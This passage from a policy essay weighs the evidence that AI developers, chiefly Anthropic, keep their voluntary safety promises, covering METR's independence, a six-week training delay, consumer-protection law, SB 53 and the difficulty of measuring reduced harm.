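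These criticisms are some evidence against the claim in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR is too close to the company to judge it. Gyges pointed out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like that might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about power is harder to answer, because METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

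METR's first assessment under the new access mainly covered the speed of research, although Amodei had promised the evaluators a much wider role. By early December, Anthropic had kept its promise of access, but evaluators had published little about what outsiders most need them to verify, such as whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

### Promises that cost something

A promise is better evidence of responsibility if the company lost something by keeping it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is one of the clearest sacrifices any developer has made. The institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use by 2026, so the limits Anthropic defended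 were narrower than its original ones.

Lotz reported that Amodei's November essay listed several steps Anthropic had taken without a law requiring them, including pausing model launches and embedding evaluators. The most expensive may be the six-week training delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay moved the start of pretraining for the company's next model from November to January, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. In July, the Future of Life Institute had complained that every company's support for a pause depended on all its main competitors stopping too. The delay goes a little further, since Anthropic didn't make it depend on anyone else.

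It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in a LessWrong forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could settle this by confirming when pretraining would otherwise have started.

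The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing. But it makes it harder for other developers to claim that investors would never tolerate a delay.

One delay also can't establish a pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

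### What makes companies keep their promises?

Precise commitments are easier to check. Wang and colleagues found that vague commitments were a main reason their two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the items. Almost any company can claim to be "advancing AI safety research", but outsiders can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and they recommend that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

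Even a precise threshold fails if the company decides, when a model reaches it, that this case shouldn't count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour thresholds even then, because people rushing to release a product will find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a release is pending.

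Outside evaluators can catch exceptions that a company would prefer not to mention, provided their contracts let them publish what they find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it didn't use that power. Under METR's newer terms, Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can reveal that Anthropic did so and whether the conclusions depended on what is missing, which makes it much harder to suppress a bad result unnoticed.

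Contracts can also protect customers. A promise to the public usually isn't a contract, so nobody can sue when a company drops it. But a hospital could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to report serious faults within three days and to pay a refund if it failed to do so. Only the parties can enforce a contract, however, and they can agree to change it. The conditions that Delaware and California attached to OpenAI's restructuring are stronger because public officials can enforce them.

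Consumer-protection authorities can act against some broken promises even when there is no contract. The Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and agreed to an order governing its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The large penalty came only in the second case because the commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

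States have already applied similar laws to claims about AI. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' records. The state alleged that the company had probably overstated the software's accuracy by advertising a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy.

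These laws work best for claims about a product people are using now. They work much less well for a promise to pause training, because few customers choose a chatbot for that reason. A company also probably hasn't deceived anyone if it openly announces a weaker policy, though it may have if it quietly stops following its policy. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, whether or not a customer relied on them. Developers can still weaken a framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

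If the authorities punish only companies that make promises, companies may promise less or hedge with phrases like "we aim to". Legal minimums that apply to every developer reduce this problem, because a company can't escape them by promising nothing. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei making a similar point about lawsuits. Amodei wants regulation in addition to ordinary liability, and wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

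### Did keeping promises reduce harm?

Almost all of this evidence is about whether companies did what they said, and far less is about whether fewer people got hurt as a result. A company can keep a promise that protects no one. After Anthropic defended its limits on military use, interviewers asked Amodei about the possible role of the company's model in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

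Safety tests come a little closer to measuring harm. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive mental health conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and it measured replies rather than injuries. The index's reviewers warned that companies with strong results on safety tests have still released products linked to serious harm.

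Better evidence is possible for everyday harms. Suppose the companion chatbot company introduces age checks in half the country first. Serious incidents fall from 40 to 30 a year per million teenagers in that half, and from 40 to 38 in the other. The rate would probably have fallen by about 2 without the checks, so they seem to have prevented about 8 incidents a year per million teenagers. The company would also need to find out whether teenagers had moved to a rival's chatbot and come to harm there.

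A developer can't cite the absence of a catastrophe as proof that its voluntary promises are working. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, there would be a 96 per cent chance of getting through two years without one. If the promises halved the risk to 1 per cent a year, that chance would rise to 98 per cent. Two years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely without the promises as with them.
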